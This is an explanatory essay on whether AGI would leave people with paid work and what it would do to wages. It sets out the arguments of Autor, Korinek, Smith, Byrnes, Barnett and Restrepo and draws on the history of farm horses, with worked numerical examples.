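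Autor and Thompson's theory is useful for judging forecasts about AI, because a count of "exposed" tasks doesn't show whether workers will gain or lose. But the theory is about the tasks that remain after automation, so it gives no reason to expect a job to survive if all its tasks are automated.

### New work and new spending

Many displaced workers, or their children, moved into jobs that hadn't existed before. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller, 2024) compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles. New entries included wind turbine technician and sommelier. About 60% of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that the Bureau had added to the index since 1940, a figure Tawil cites in a survey of the AI jobs debate for the Carnegie Endowment.

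The new job titles appeared more often in occupations where inventions extended what workers could do. From 1940 to 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since then, more of it has been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser degree, low-paid services. A newer paper by the same four economists found that 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* New work also tends to pay more, because few people yet have the expertise it requires.

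The 60% figure does not mean that technology added 60% more jobs, or that 60% of the workers of 1940 lost their jobs. Some new job titles describe a narrower version of an old job, and population growth would have required more jobs anyway.

Rising incomes also helped pay for new jobs. About 40% of American workers worked on farms in 1900, compared with less than 2% now. Farm machinery made food cheaper, but people can only eat so much. A household that spends 40 of its 100 units of income on food might spend 60 when its income reaches 300, so the amount left for everything else rises from 60 to 240.

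Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-Run Income and Price Effects*, estimated how much of the move from farms to factories to services came from rising incomes and how much from changing prices. They used data on 39 countries, along with household surveys from the United States and India. For services and food, their approach amounts to this:

log(spending on services ÷ spending on food) = constant + (1 − σ) × log(price of services ÷ price of food) + b × log(real income)

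Here σ measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. If it is below 1, people hardly cut back when haircuts become more expensive relative to bread, so a growing share of their money goes on haircuts. The coefficient b measures how strongly rising income shifts spending towards services even if prices don't change. According to Imas's summary in *What will be scarce?*, income effects account for more than 75% of the historical shift. Imas expects people to go on wanting services from other people.

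Income effects can create demand for new work even when automation is not making services relatively more expensive. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a comment on Restrepo's paper, gives healthcare, entertainment and education as examples of where the extra income goes. Historically, spending on these services created jobs because nobody could provide them without nurses, musicians and teachers. If machines could provide them equally well, richer customers could spend more on healthcare without creating more jobs for nurses.

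### Whether AI breaks the pattern

Every earlier wave of automation left valuable work that machines couldn't do and people could learn. Chandar's *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* describes these remaining human tasks as "weak links" in production, which kept demand for workers up while everything around them became more productive. The descendants of hand spinners could work in factories, and people who would have become telephone operators could become secretaries. Without that remaining work, retraining would have been pointless, and richer customers would have spent their money on services provided by machines.

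The claim that technology has always created new jobs is based on experience with machines that had limited abilities. Korinek says in the lecture that no economic law guarantees labour a special role, and that its importance over the past 200 years was only an observed pattern.

Korinek thinks AGI would end the scarcity that made labour more valuable after 1800, because anyone who wanted more workers could build another server farm or robot. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes Korinek's prediction that if the quest for AGI succeeds, "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution". Labour would instead lose the value it had gained, much as horses lost theirs to the combustion engine. *What if labor becomes unnecessary* (2026) reproduces an argument from the New York Times round table that new jobs would still appear, but machines would learn them faster and do them more cheaply than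 people.

Rising wages in the meantime would not prove this wrong. In one simulation by Korinek and Suh, automation raises wages until machines can do roughly 80% of tasks, because people are still needed for the rest, and then wages plummet. The 80% figure depends on their assumptions, but any model with this pattern would show decades of rising wages before the collapse.

Korinek debated the question in the Wall Street Journal in June 2026 with David Autor, an economist at MIT, and Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale. Autor argued that technology automates some work, complements other work and creates new expertise. MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* quotes him doubting a future in which "human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how have no economic value". AEI's *The end of work* explains his argument that AI could also spread expertise, for example by letting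 nurses do more of the diagnosis now reserved for doctors.

Under Autor and Thompson's theory, if AI takes over the expert part of diagnosis, more people can do the remaining work, which is good for patients and nurses but tends to lower doctors' pay. This change helps workers as a whole only while nurses still add something that the AI cannot.

Gimbel is more interested in the transition than in where the economy ends up. The pressing question, Gimbel says in Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, is how painful the technological shock will be. The telephone operators are a good reason to take this question seriously, since many of them did not benefit when the next generation adjusted successfully.

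The Economist gives a historical reason to expect a slow transition. It cites Robert Gordon's finding that since 1300, GDP per person in the world's most advanced economy has never grown by more than about 2.5% a year for long. If growth in the United States exceeded that rate while real wages were weak and profits jumped, it would be an early sign that AI was different. This is a sensible test for a sudden shock, but it could miss the danger in Korinek and Suh's simulation, in which wages do well until late in the process.

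The two sides disagree mostly about how much AI will be able to do, and less about economics. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* includes scenarios in which human labour becomes obsolete, and Korinek expects disruption followed by recovery if AI advances only modestly. If machines can do everything, Korinek has the stronger argument, because new work would no longer have to go to people. The historical record doesn't show whether that will happen, since no earlier machine came close to doing everything.

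A useful measure is how long people do a new kind of work before machines start doing it. Secretarial work employed several generations before computers took over much of it. If AI agents could learn a new occupation within months of its appearance, the census could keep adding job titles while very few people had time to build a career in any of the new occupations.

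## Whether people keep paid work when machines are better at everything

People could still have paid work even if machines became better than them at every job, including jobs that nobody has invented yet. In the early 19th century, David Ricardo explained how a country that is worse than its neighbour at making everything can still gain from trading with it. His reasoning also applies to people and machines, but it doesn't show whether people could live on the pay.

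### A worker who is worse at both jobs

You have a comparative advantage in a task if you can do it at a lower opportunity cost than someone else, even if you are worse at it. Suppose an architecture firm has one machine and one employee, and each can draw plans or answer clients' letters.

| | Plans per hour | Letters per hour | Plans given up per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
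| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

Suppose a firm has a machine that is ten times as good as a person at making plans and twice as good at answering letters. The firm gives up half a plan for every letter the machine answers, but only a tenth of a plan for every letter the person answers. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in answering letters.

Suppose a firm receives ten letters an hour. If the machine answers them, it has half an hour left to draw 5 plans, while the person draws 1, for a total of 6. If the person answers them, the machine draws 10 plans. The firm gets four more plans an hour by giving the letters to the person, even though the machine answers them faster.

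The same numbers also give a range for the wage. Without the employee to answer letters, the machine would draw only 5 plans an hour, so the employee is worth up to 5 plans an hour to the firm. The employee could draw 1 plan an hour working alone and won't accept less than that. If a plan sells for $20, the wage will be between $20 and $100 an hour.

### Smith's argument from limited compute

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) applied this reasoning to AI and started a long argument. Smith grants that AI may one day be better than people at every conceivable task, but still thinks it is possible, perhaps even likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs.

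Smith's first example is an old one from economics textbooks. Marc is a venture capitalist and an extremely fast typist, but he hires a slower typist as his secretary because typing would take time away from his deals. The secretary has a job because there is only one Marc. Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint, meaning a limit on one producer that doesn't apply to the other. For AI, the limit would be compute, which human workers don't use. Econlib also argues that people are limited by time and AI by compute, and that these limits are different enough to keep people in work.

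In Smith's second example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by working as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so using it as a doctor gives up $1,000. The human therefore sees the patient, even though the AI is five times as good at it.

Smith expects such jobs to pay well because an economy full of AI would be very rich. If output per person reached $10 million a year, people with incomes that high would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

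When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he complained that most readers had taken it as a guarantee. He had claimed only that people might keep good jobs if something limits the total amount of AI without limiting people. He suggested two possible limits, a shortage of compute and restrictions on data centres' use of land and energy, and said the essay could be read as a case for some such restrictions.

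### When anyone can buy another machine

The secretary's position would be very different if Marc could be copied for the price of a typewriter. He would buy one copy to do the typing, then more copies until no remaining deal was worth another copy's time. Similarly, chip makers have a reason to keep adding compute as long as each additional unit earns more than it costs to make and run.

In Smith's example, compute earns $2,000 in engineering while it is scarce. As the supply grows, it is used for less valuable engineering work. Once the next engineering job is worth only $900, the next unit of compute earns more as a doctor. If the price of a unit eventually falls to $50, a human doctor who is a fifth as good can charge about $10 for the same hour. Even that assumes patients would accept five mediocre appointments in place of one excellent one.

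With machines that anyone can buy more of, pay therefore has a ceiling:

highest wage = cost of a machine hour × machine hours needed to do one hour of a person's work

Suppose a machine costs $0.50 an hour and works exactly as fast as a person, who needs to earn $2 an hour to survive. No employer will pay the person more than $0.50 an hour. Everyone who accepts that wage can find work, but nobody can live on it. In the architecture firm, where the machine answers letters twice as fast as the employee, the most the firm would pay the employee is $0.25 an hour. If the law set a minimum wage of $10 an hour, there would be no job.

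Comparative advantage still holds in this case because the opportunity costs in the table haven't changed, so the person should still answer the letters. But as *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out, the principle doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. Restrepo finds a similar ceiling on pay in a full model of growth, where wages settle at the value of the compute that could do the same work.

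If machines also made food and housing cheap, the cost of staying alive might fall from $2 an hour to $0.20, and $0.50 would be a comfortable wage. Suppose machine time is the only cost of a plan. If it costs $0.50 an hour, a plan costs $0.05, and a wage of $0.25 buys five plans, as many as the highest possible wage bought when the firm had only one machine. Cheap machines make workers poor only if something people need to live or to do their jobs, most obviously land or energy, doesn't get cheaper too.

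The usual theory of trade implies only that people who trade will do at least as well as they would by making everything themselves. That protects someone who owns a farm, but it does little for a person who rents a flat and has no way to grow food.

Some people say that compute will become too cheap for any of this to matter. Smith replies that as AI expands, the economy produces more and people want to spend more on whatever AI does best. The opportunity cost of using AI for anything else would then keep rising without limit, however much compute there was. This could happen only if valuable new uses for compute appear faster than new chips do.

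Smith also doubts that chip supply can grow so easily, citing Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. This is weak evidence, because a factory that costs twice as much can still make computing cheaper if its chips do far more than twice as many calculations.

In a later update, Smith accepts much of the pessimists' case about pay. He notes that when wages plummet in Korinek and Suh's simulation, they don't fall to zero. People would lose the premium they now earn for skills that machines lack, and would earn only what comparative advantage gives them. This supports the case for "plentiful" jobs better than the case for "high-paying" ones.

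### Byrnes's trilemma

In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes traces the disagreement to two principles that economists trust for good reasons.

The first is that when a population grows, wages may dip for a while, but people soon find new productive things to do. The second is that when demand for a manufactured product rises, its price may jump, but companies build more factories, learn to make the product better and bring the cost down, often to less than it was before.

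AGI would be both labour and a manufactured good. Byrnes imagines a package of chips, software, electricity and remote-controlled robots that could do whatever ambitious adults do, including founding companies. If there is always a use for more labour, the package should stay expensive, and people should still earn good money alongside it. But if manufactured goods always get cheaper, its price should fall towards the cost of making it, and people who compete with it won't earn enough to eat.

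Byrnes thinks both forces would operate at once. Companies would rush to make more chips and robots whenever the price of this labour was high, and AGI entrepreneurs would find new uses for it whenever the price was low. The price would depend on which side was growing faster, and the economy would grow by far more than 100% a year. That conflicts with a third principle, that economies never grow nearly that fast. Byrnes calls this a trilemma because nobody can consistently hold all three principles.

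Byrnes doesn't say in the post which side would win the race, but in the comments he agrees with a reader who expects human labour to lose its value. Based on how much calculation a human brain does, he guesses that AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour to run at today's prices. If such a system only matched a person's speed, the wage ceiling would be $0.10, a twentieth of the $2 needed to survive in the earlier example.

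The historical evidence that new uses for labour keep appearing comes entirely from human workers. Each takes nearly two decades to raise, and populations rarely grow by more than a few per cent a year, so new kinds of work have had plenty of time to appear. That record can't show what would happen if the supply of workers doubled every year. The evidence that manufactured goods get cheaper includes computer chips, which AGI would run on. Byrnes's second principle therefore seems the safer guide to the long run, although compute could stay expensive and people could stay well paid for years while factories expanded to meet demand.

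In another exchange under the post, a reader responded to the point that less skilled people find jobs today despite competition from more skilled ones. The reader replied that if there were 100 AI workers for every person, unemployment could be only 1% with every human out of work. The economy would have found uses for nearly all its labour, as the first principle predicts.

### Barnett's argument that wages could fall below subsistence

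A more formal version of the pessimistic case comes from Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, which Epoch AI published. It starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

output = A × L^a × K^b

L is the amount of labour, K is the amount of physical capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b are both between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds:

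wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

Because a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so more labour lowers wages unless something else changes. If AGI can do any job a person can, each new AI worker adds to L. Barnett thinks AI workers could multiply much faster than the things they need to work with. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking.

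As Barnett says, this first version is too simple because AI workers would also build factories and improve technology. If labour and capital grow together and nothing else is scarce, wages don't fall. Barnett therefore adds a third input that nobody can produce more of, such as land (W). Output is then A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where the three exponents add up to 1. The table shows what happens to a wage of 100 with illustrative exponents of a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1.

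| Change | New wage |
|---|---|
| 100 times as much labour | 10 |
| 100 times as much labour and capital | 63 |
| 100 times as much labour, capital and land | 100 |
| 100 times as much labour and capital, and technology twice as good | 126 |

Even when land plays only a small part in production, its scarcity lowers wages by more than a third, but one doubling of technology more than offsets that loss. This is why Barnett is fairly optimistic about the years just after AGI, when AI researchers might speed up innovation.

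Barnett doesn't think this can last, because physics limits how good technology can get. If productivity grew just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When innovation slows, the number of AI workers can keep growing while land and energy can't, and wages fall as they did in farming societies before 1800.

In those societies, wages settled at subsistence because people who earned less starved. AI workers would remove that floor, because their numbers could keep growing until wages barely covered the energy an AI needs, which might be much less than a person needs. Machines could also outbid people for farmland, as in the earlier wheat field example, making food more expensive while wages fell.

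Barnett guessed in January 2025 that there was about a 1 in 3 chance of human wages crashing below subsistence within 20 years, and about a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These are personal judgements, not results of the formula. They allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and a period in which nobody trusts AI to manage or govern. They cover only wages, and Barnett is broadly optimistic about living standards, since people could have income from investments, governments or charity.

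The argument about the direction of wages is stronger than the argument about dates. Barnett believes technology is still far from its physical limits, and the 30,000-year calculation doesn't show that innovation will slow by 2125. For wages to crash within a century, either growth would have to be so fast that the limits arrived early, or the number of AI workers would have to grow faster than factories, power stations and land use well before then. The second possibility is easier to watch for. If land rents and electricity prices rose steadily faster than pay while AI workers multiplied, Barnett's mechanism would already be operating.

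### What happened to horses

Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that humans would become less important in production, just as horses had in farming before tractors replaced almost all of them. The comparison seemed timely because American unemployment had passed 10% the year before. But unemployment then fell, and most economists came to treat Leontief's warning as another failed prediction.

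The early history of horse labour looks a lot like the history of human labour. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road. Cheaper transport increased the amount of cargo, and demand for horses held up, though some people had expected canals to put them out of work. Railways later ruined the long-distance coaches, and the number running between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the station, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

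The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below two million by 1924, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark. He says there was always a wage at which all the horses could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

The number of horses and mules on US farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). The later figures in the table come from *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959).

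| Year | Horses and mules on US farms |
|---|---|
| 1918 | 26.7 million |
| 1930 | 19.1 million |
| 1940 | 14.5 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million |
| 1958 | 3.3 million |

Andy Jones's essay *Horses* (2025) uses this history to argue that steady progress in machines can cause demand for whatever they replace to collapse suddenly. Jones says 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. By Csorba's figures, the number on farms fell by about 59% over those two decades and took four decades to fall by nearly 90%. Jones's argument fits horses in cities and mines better. By an estimate that Olmstead and Rhode cite, the number of horses and mules off farms fell from 2.13 million in 1920 to 380,000 in 1925.

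Farm horses lasted longer because early tractors could do only some of their work. The first gasoline tractors were huge and could plough but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. A general-purpose model that could do both appeared in 1924, and rubber tyres, which made tractors much better at hauling, followed in 1932. In 1940, about four-fifths of farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. In 1956, a third of American farms still used horses or mules for at least one day of farm work, but two-thirds of those farms used them on fewer than ten days in the year.

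Comparative advantage explains why some horses kept working beside tractors and why most didn't. In the LessWrong post's example, a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, and each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if hauling 10 ton-miles earns less than the horse's daily upkeep, the farmer does better without the horse.

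The post uses this example against the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues, who argued in 2015 that comparative advantage strongly suggests most workers will still have useful tasks. The horse's task was still useful in their sense, but it was worth less than the cost of the horse's feed.

Cheaper feed might have saved the horses, and the price of hay did halve between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. But horses also needed stables, veterinary care and much of the farmer's time. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that by 1944, American farmers spent 760 million fewer hours a year looking after draft animals than they had around 1920. Likewise, cheap food won't be enough for people if housing or medical care stays expensive.

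Land also played a part in what happened to horses, much as Barnett expects it to for people. A farm horse needed about three acres of cropland for its feed, and between 1880 and 1920 draft animals ate the output of about 22% of American cropland. As tractors spread, farmers switched most of that land to growing food and fibre for people, which earned more.

### How people differ from horses

The most obvious difference between people and horses is that people can own things. When tractors made the land used for horses more valuable for other purposes, the landowners benefited. A person who owns land, or shares in companies that make AI, would gain as those assets rose in price, even if nobody would pay for that person's work. This is a reason to expect that some people will have an income, as a later section on ownership discusses, but it doesn't make anyone's labour worth more or help those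 who own very little.

People also vote, and Smith thinks most governments would limit AI's energy use or tax its owners before letting their citizens starve. But Smith also gives two examples of markets sending resources to richer buyers far away. Farm businesses use most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 19th century. Indians under British rule couldn't vote out their government, so the famine is better evidence about people without political power than about citizens of a democracy. Government protection would therefore depend on people keeping their political power after employers stopped needing them.

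Another difference is that people can learn almost any job, while a horse can mainly pull and carry. When engines replaced their horses, coachmen could become bus drivers. This flexibility is probably why two centuries of machines have not displaced people the way a few decades of engines displaced horses. It won't help once machines can learn every new job as well as people can. Horses also found new work, around the railway stations, until a machine could do that too.

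People can also become more productive with better tools, whereas the horses of 1950 pulled no more than those of 1910. A model in the comments on the LessWrong post estimates how much this might help. Investors in the model can spend money either on tools for people or on machines that work alone. As the machines get better, investors give people fewer tools, and wages tend to fall. If capital's share of income is one third, a traditional figure, wages hold steady when people's tools improve at least a third as fast as the machines. If the machines improved by 10% a year, people's tools would need to improve by about 3.3%. If the tools improved by only 1% or 2%, human labour would eventually become obsolete in the model. Governments and companies could try to keep people's tools improving fast enough, so this is one of the few places where deliberate policy might affect wages directly.

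Finally, people may keep some paid work because customers want a human to do it. The United States had 5.3 million horses in 1999, more than in 1960, and almost all of them were for recreation. Tractors can't replace a riding horse, and a machine may be no substitute for a human singer or priest. The later section on human-made services discusses how much such work could pay. Byrnes argues that if people could earn money only by selling such work to one another, and spent it on goods made by machines, they would run out of money unless they also had income from somewhere else, such as property or government payments.

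### Why we don't trade with ants

People who expect advanced AI to have no use for humans sometimes point out that we don't trade with ants. But a colony of ants could clear crumbs from a café floor or clean the inside of a pipe in exchange for a little sugar, and both sides could gain. We don't trade with ants because nobody can explain a job to a colony or make a deal with it that it will keep.

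A transaction cost is the cost of arranging a trade and making sure both sides keep to it. Simple examples of comparative advantage leave this cost out, but if it is larger than the gain from trading, the two sides won't trade, even though each has a comparative advantage in something.

Ants are a poor comparison in one respect. AI systems can already talk to us, and people can follow instructions and sign contracts. The cost of dealing with a person should be far lower than the cost of dealing with ants. But the gain from employing a person gets smaller as machines improve, so even a small transaction cost can eventually rule it out:

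highest wage = cost of the machine time saved − cost of dealing with the person

In the architecture firm, an hour of the employee's work saves half a machine hour, which is worth $0.25. Suppose a better machine costs the same $0.50 an hour but can answer an hour's worth of the employee's letters in one minute. An hour of the employee's work now saves the firm less than one cent. That saving has to cover the cost of explaining the job, checking the letters, fixing mistakes, providing a desk and running the payroll. If those things cost two cents an hour, the firm would lose money even if the employee worked for free.

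Smith's argument is stronger here if compute is scarce, because a minute of machine time might then be worth hundreds of dollars, easily enough to cover the cost of a desk. But mistakes would also become more expensive. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, objects that the theory depends on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world so different from ours. The assumption that people and machines can cooperate instantly and at no cost looks likely to fail. Byrnes makes a similar point with the example of a moody seven-year-old, whom no superintelligent chief executive would pay more than the cost of another copy of itself.

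Transaction costs can also rise as machines take over the places where people work. One reader of the LessWrong post suggested that horses became less useful partly because cities rebuilt their roads for cars and left nowhere to tie up a horse outside a shop. Something similar could happen in an office where 99% of the staff were AI agents. Much office work is dealing with colleagues, and a person as capable as ever would get less done if their AI colleagues had to slow down for every conversation with them.

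## A model in which growth no longer depends on human work

Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* models an economy that has AGI and keeps adding compute. In the model, long-run growth comes entirely from compute. People still work and earn wages, but labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

### What the model assumes

The model begins with a list of every kind of work that helps to produce something valuable. For each kind, people and machines both contribute:

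work done = hours of human work + (compute used ÷ compute needed to replace one human hour)

If 5 units of compute can do an hour of a translator's work, then 3 hours of translators' time and 20 units of compute produce as much as 7 hours of translators' time.

In the model, work that no machine can do requires infinite compute. Restrepo assumes that with AGI, the compute required for each kind of work eventually becomes finite and then stabilizes. He also assumes that total compute grows without limit. As evidence, he notes that the world's computing capacity rose from about 10^15 operations a second in 1980 to 10^18 in 2007 and about 10^21 now, and he cites an estimate that 10^54 may be possible in the long run.

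Restrepo's model covers physical work by defining compute to include the energy machines need. It also covers social tasks, with Restrepo arguing that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch. His example is an AI therapist that knows you perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour. Thompson and colleagues doubt that this works for sport, which people watch because other people are struggling, and a later section discusses such goods. But they also show that growth doesn't require machines to do everything, only some set of tasks that could expand output indefinitely by itself.

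### Bottleneck and supplementary work

A kind of work is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Restrepo suggests producing energy, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping order as examples. Work is supplementary if output could grow without limit while both the amount of that work and the value of one more unit stayed bounded. His examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and probably academic economics. He doesn't claim to know where the line between the two falls, since it depends on what people will want in the future.

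The word "bottleneck" has caused some confusion. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the paper, Benzell and Fradkin recall that economists at the conference where Restrepo presented it took the word to mean a small step that machines can't yet do, such as supplying a bank account number. In the model, a bottleneck is work the economy needs more and more of, whether people or machines do it. Benzell compares bottleneck work to peanut butter for someone who eats it only with jelly, and supplementary work to margarine for someone who already has butter.

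### Why machines end up doing all the bottleneck work

Restrepo's slides use an example of bread and wine to show why people and machines need not each specialise, even though comparative advantage seems to imply that they should.

Suppose 100 people eat meals of one loaf of bread and one bottle of wine. A person can make one loaf or one bottle a day. A machine needs 1 unit of compute to make a loaf and 10 to make a bottle. People have a comparative advantage in wine, because a bottle takes a person as much time as one loaf but takes a machine as much compute as ten.

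With 100 units of compute a day, specialising works perfectly. Machines bake 100 loaves, people make 100 bottles, and there are 100 meals. But if compute grows to 1,200 units and everyone keeps specialising, there will be 1,200 loaves but still only 100 bottles, and so only 100 meals. Using 200 units of compute for bread and the other 1,000 for wine is much better, because it makes 200 loaves and, together with the people's wine, 200 bottles, which is enough for 200 meals.

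The people still make only wine, in line with comparative advantage, but they are no longer its only producers. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's theory never required both sides to specialise. When one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods.

As compute grows, a fixed amount of bottleneck work that only people do either holds back output or becomes so valuable that it is worth using compute to do more of it. Supplementary work may be left to people, because the economy can grow without more of it.

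### From multiplying to adding

Once machines do some of every kind of work, a person's work is worth a fixed amount of compute, which Restrepo calls the person's compute-equivalent. It is the compute needed to replace them in whichever of their possible tasks takes the most compute. In the example, each person's work is worth 10 units, because they save that much compute by making a bottle of wine.

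The 100 people are therefore worth 1,000 units. Adding the machines' 1,200 gives 2,200 units, and a meal takes 11 units (1 for the bread and 10 for the wine), so there are 200 meals:

meals = (compute + 10 × people) ÷ 11

If all work is bottleneck work, Restrepo shows that the whole economy ends up with a formula of this kind:

output = A × (compute + compute-equivalent of all human work)

A, the output from one more unit of compute, is 1/11 of a meal here. The result requires constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, but it doesn't depend on the details of how the economy combines different kinds of work.

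Restrepo's formula adds the contributions of people and machines. Many standard models of today's economy multiply them instead, so more machines make each worker more productive. Under Restrepo's formula, if everyone stopped working, output would fall from 200 meals to 109 with 1,200 units of compute, and from about 100,091 to 100,000 with 1.1 million units.

Restrepo also considers what happens when machines do scientific research. In the growth models he builds on, the supply of researchers limits discovery, so long-run progress depends on population growth. With AGI it depends on compute instead, and growth could continue while the population shrank:

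growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 2 and compute grows by 10% a year, output grows by 15%. This is faster than growth without automated science, but output growth becomes explosive only if compute growth does.

### Wages and labour's share

In the model, what a worker adds to output is the value of the compute they save:

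wage = A × the worker's compute-equivalent

In the example this is 10/11, or about 0.91 meals a day, and more compute doesn't change it.

| Compute | Meals | Daily wage, in meals | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 200 | 0.91 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 109,000 | 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.9% |

Labour's share can be no larger than the share of human "compute" in the total:

labour share ≤ human compute ÷ (machine compute + human compute)

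As a rough illustration, suppose that replacing a person takes 10^16 operations a second, at the low end of one range Restrepo cites for the human brain. Replacing eight billion people would then take 8 × 10^25. If machines could perform 10^28 operations a second, labour's share would be at most about 0.8%.

This percentage is very sensitive to the estimate for a brain. At 10^18 operations a second, the top of the range, the limit on labour's share would be 44%. At 10^15, a lower figure Restrepo uses elsewhere in the paper, it would be 0.08%. The software that replaces a worker might also need far more or far less calculation than the worker's brain does. If compute keeps growing, these uncertainties don't change where labour's share ends up, but they could change when it gets there by many years.

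The press article *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 10^18 as the capacity of all human brains combined, but that figure is an estimate for one brain. The mistake makes labour's share in the example look too small, at one ten-billionth.

The world's AI computing capacity is still far below 10^28 operations a second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips in January 2026. An H100 does roughly 10^15 operations a second, so total capacity was about 1.5 × 10^22 and would have to grow more than 600,000-fold to reach 10^28. Epoch AI estimates that capacity tripled in 2025. If it tripled every year, it would reach 10^28 in about 12 years, but at 30% growth a year it would take about 50.

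Benzell thinks labour's share will very probably fall a long way within a century of AGI, perhaps to between 5% and 20%. He puts the chance of it falling below 1% in that time at less than 10%. Fradkin doubts that we can learn much about the next hundred years from results about the infinite future. He seems right about the exact share, though even a fall from 60% to 10% would be an enormous change.

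### Why some work stays human and still pays badly

Suppose a restaurant pays violinists $20 an hour, and the compute needed to replace one is worth $30 an hour. The restaurant keeps its violinists because the compute earns more elsewhere. If violinists became so popular that their pay rose to $35, restaurants would switch to machines. Violinists therefore can't earn more than $30 for long, even if the economy grows a thousandfold.

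In Restrepo's model, supplementary work can stay human because the workers who do it earn less than it would cost to replace them. Their pay is low because there are already plenty of people to do the work. Restrepo concludes that these jobs could be stable but can't offer wages that keep rising.

The headline of Lichtenberg's article goes further than the paper. Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that machines might never take over much of today's work. He doesn't estimate how much of that work is supplementary. If all of it turned out to be bottleneck work, machines would do some of the work in every job.

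### Smooth and abrupt transitions

Wages could reach the same end point by very different paths. Restrepo compares a transition limited by compute with one limited by what AI can do. For this comparison, he assumes that all work is bottleneck work and that using more compute in one part of the economy makes labour more valuable in the others.

If the software exists but chips are scarce, companies automate the tasks that need the least compute first. For example, paralegals might sort documents, draft contracts and interview witnesses, with each task needing more compute to automate than the one before. When machines start sorting documents, paralegals' pay slips for a while as they gradually move to the other two tasks. Once they have all moved, their pay rises again until machines start drafting. Machines begin interviewing witnesses only when paralegals' pay has risen to the cost of the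 compute that could do it, so their pay doesn't suddenly drop. Total wages across the economy rise throughout.

If chips are plentiful but the software to automate a task doesn't exist yet, pay can change abruptly. Paralegals might earn a large premium for interviewing witnesses as long as no machine can do it, because cases can't proceed without the interviews. When the software arrives, law firms adopt it at once, and the paralegals, who have no other task to move to, lose the whole premium.

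Lichtenberg sees a resemblance to the present, when construction workers on data centre projects earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32% more than those on other projects. This premium is consistent with an abrupt transition, but construction workers also earn more in an ordinary construction boom. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two transitions because fields differ widely in how much compute they need and how quickly their software improves.

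### Whether average wages would end up higher

Restrepo claims that workers as a group would earn more after AGI than before it, because they could always set up a zone without AGI. Suppose 1% of workers, with a typical mix of skills, moved there and produced things the old way. They would make 1% of what the old economy made, and the rest of the economy would lose their contribution, which is 1% of total wages after AGI. If total wages had been higher before AGI, the move would increase total output. But a competitive economy already allocates workers to produce as much as possible, so total wages after AGI must be at least as high as before.

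The old economy in this argument has no compute and no automation. Thompson and colleagues object that today's economy is already partly automated, and it is unclear whether workers would gain from automating the rest. The bread and wine example shows that Restrepo's theorem and this objection can both be right.

| Stage | Daily wage, in meals |
|---|---|
| No machines | 0.50 |
| Machines can make bread but not wine | 1.00 |
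| Machines can make both | 0.91 |

Without machines, each person makes both bread and wine, enough for half a meal a day. With 1,200 units of compute and machines that can only bake, there is more bread than anyone can use, so each bottle of wine makes one more meal and a winemaker earns a whole meal a day. Once machines can also make wine, output doubles from 100 meals to 200, but wages fall by 9%. If a machine needed 1 unit of compute to make a bottle instead of 10, wages would fall back to half a meal a day.

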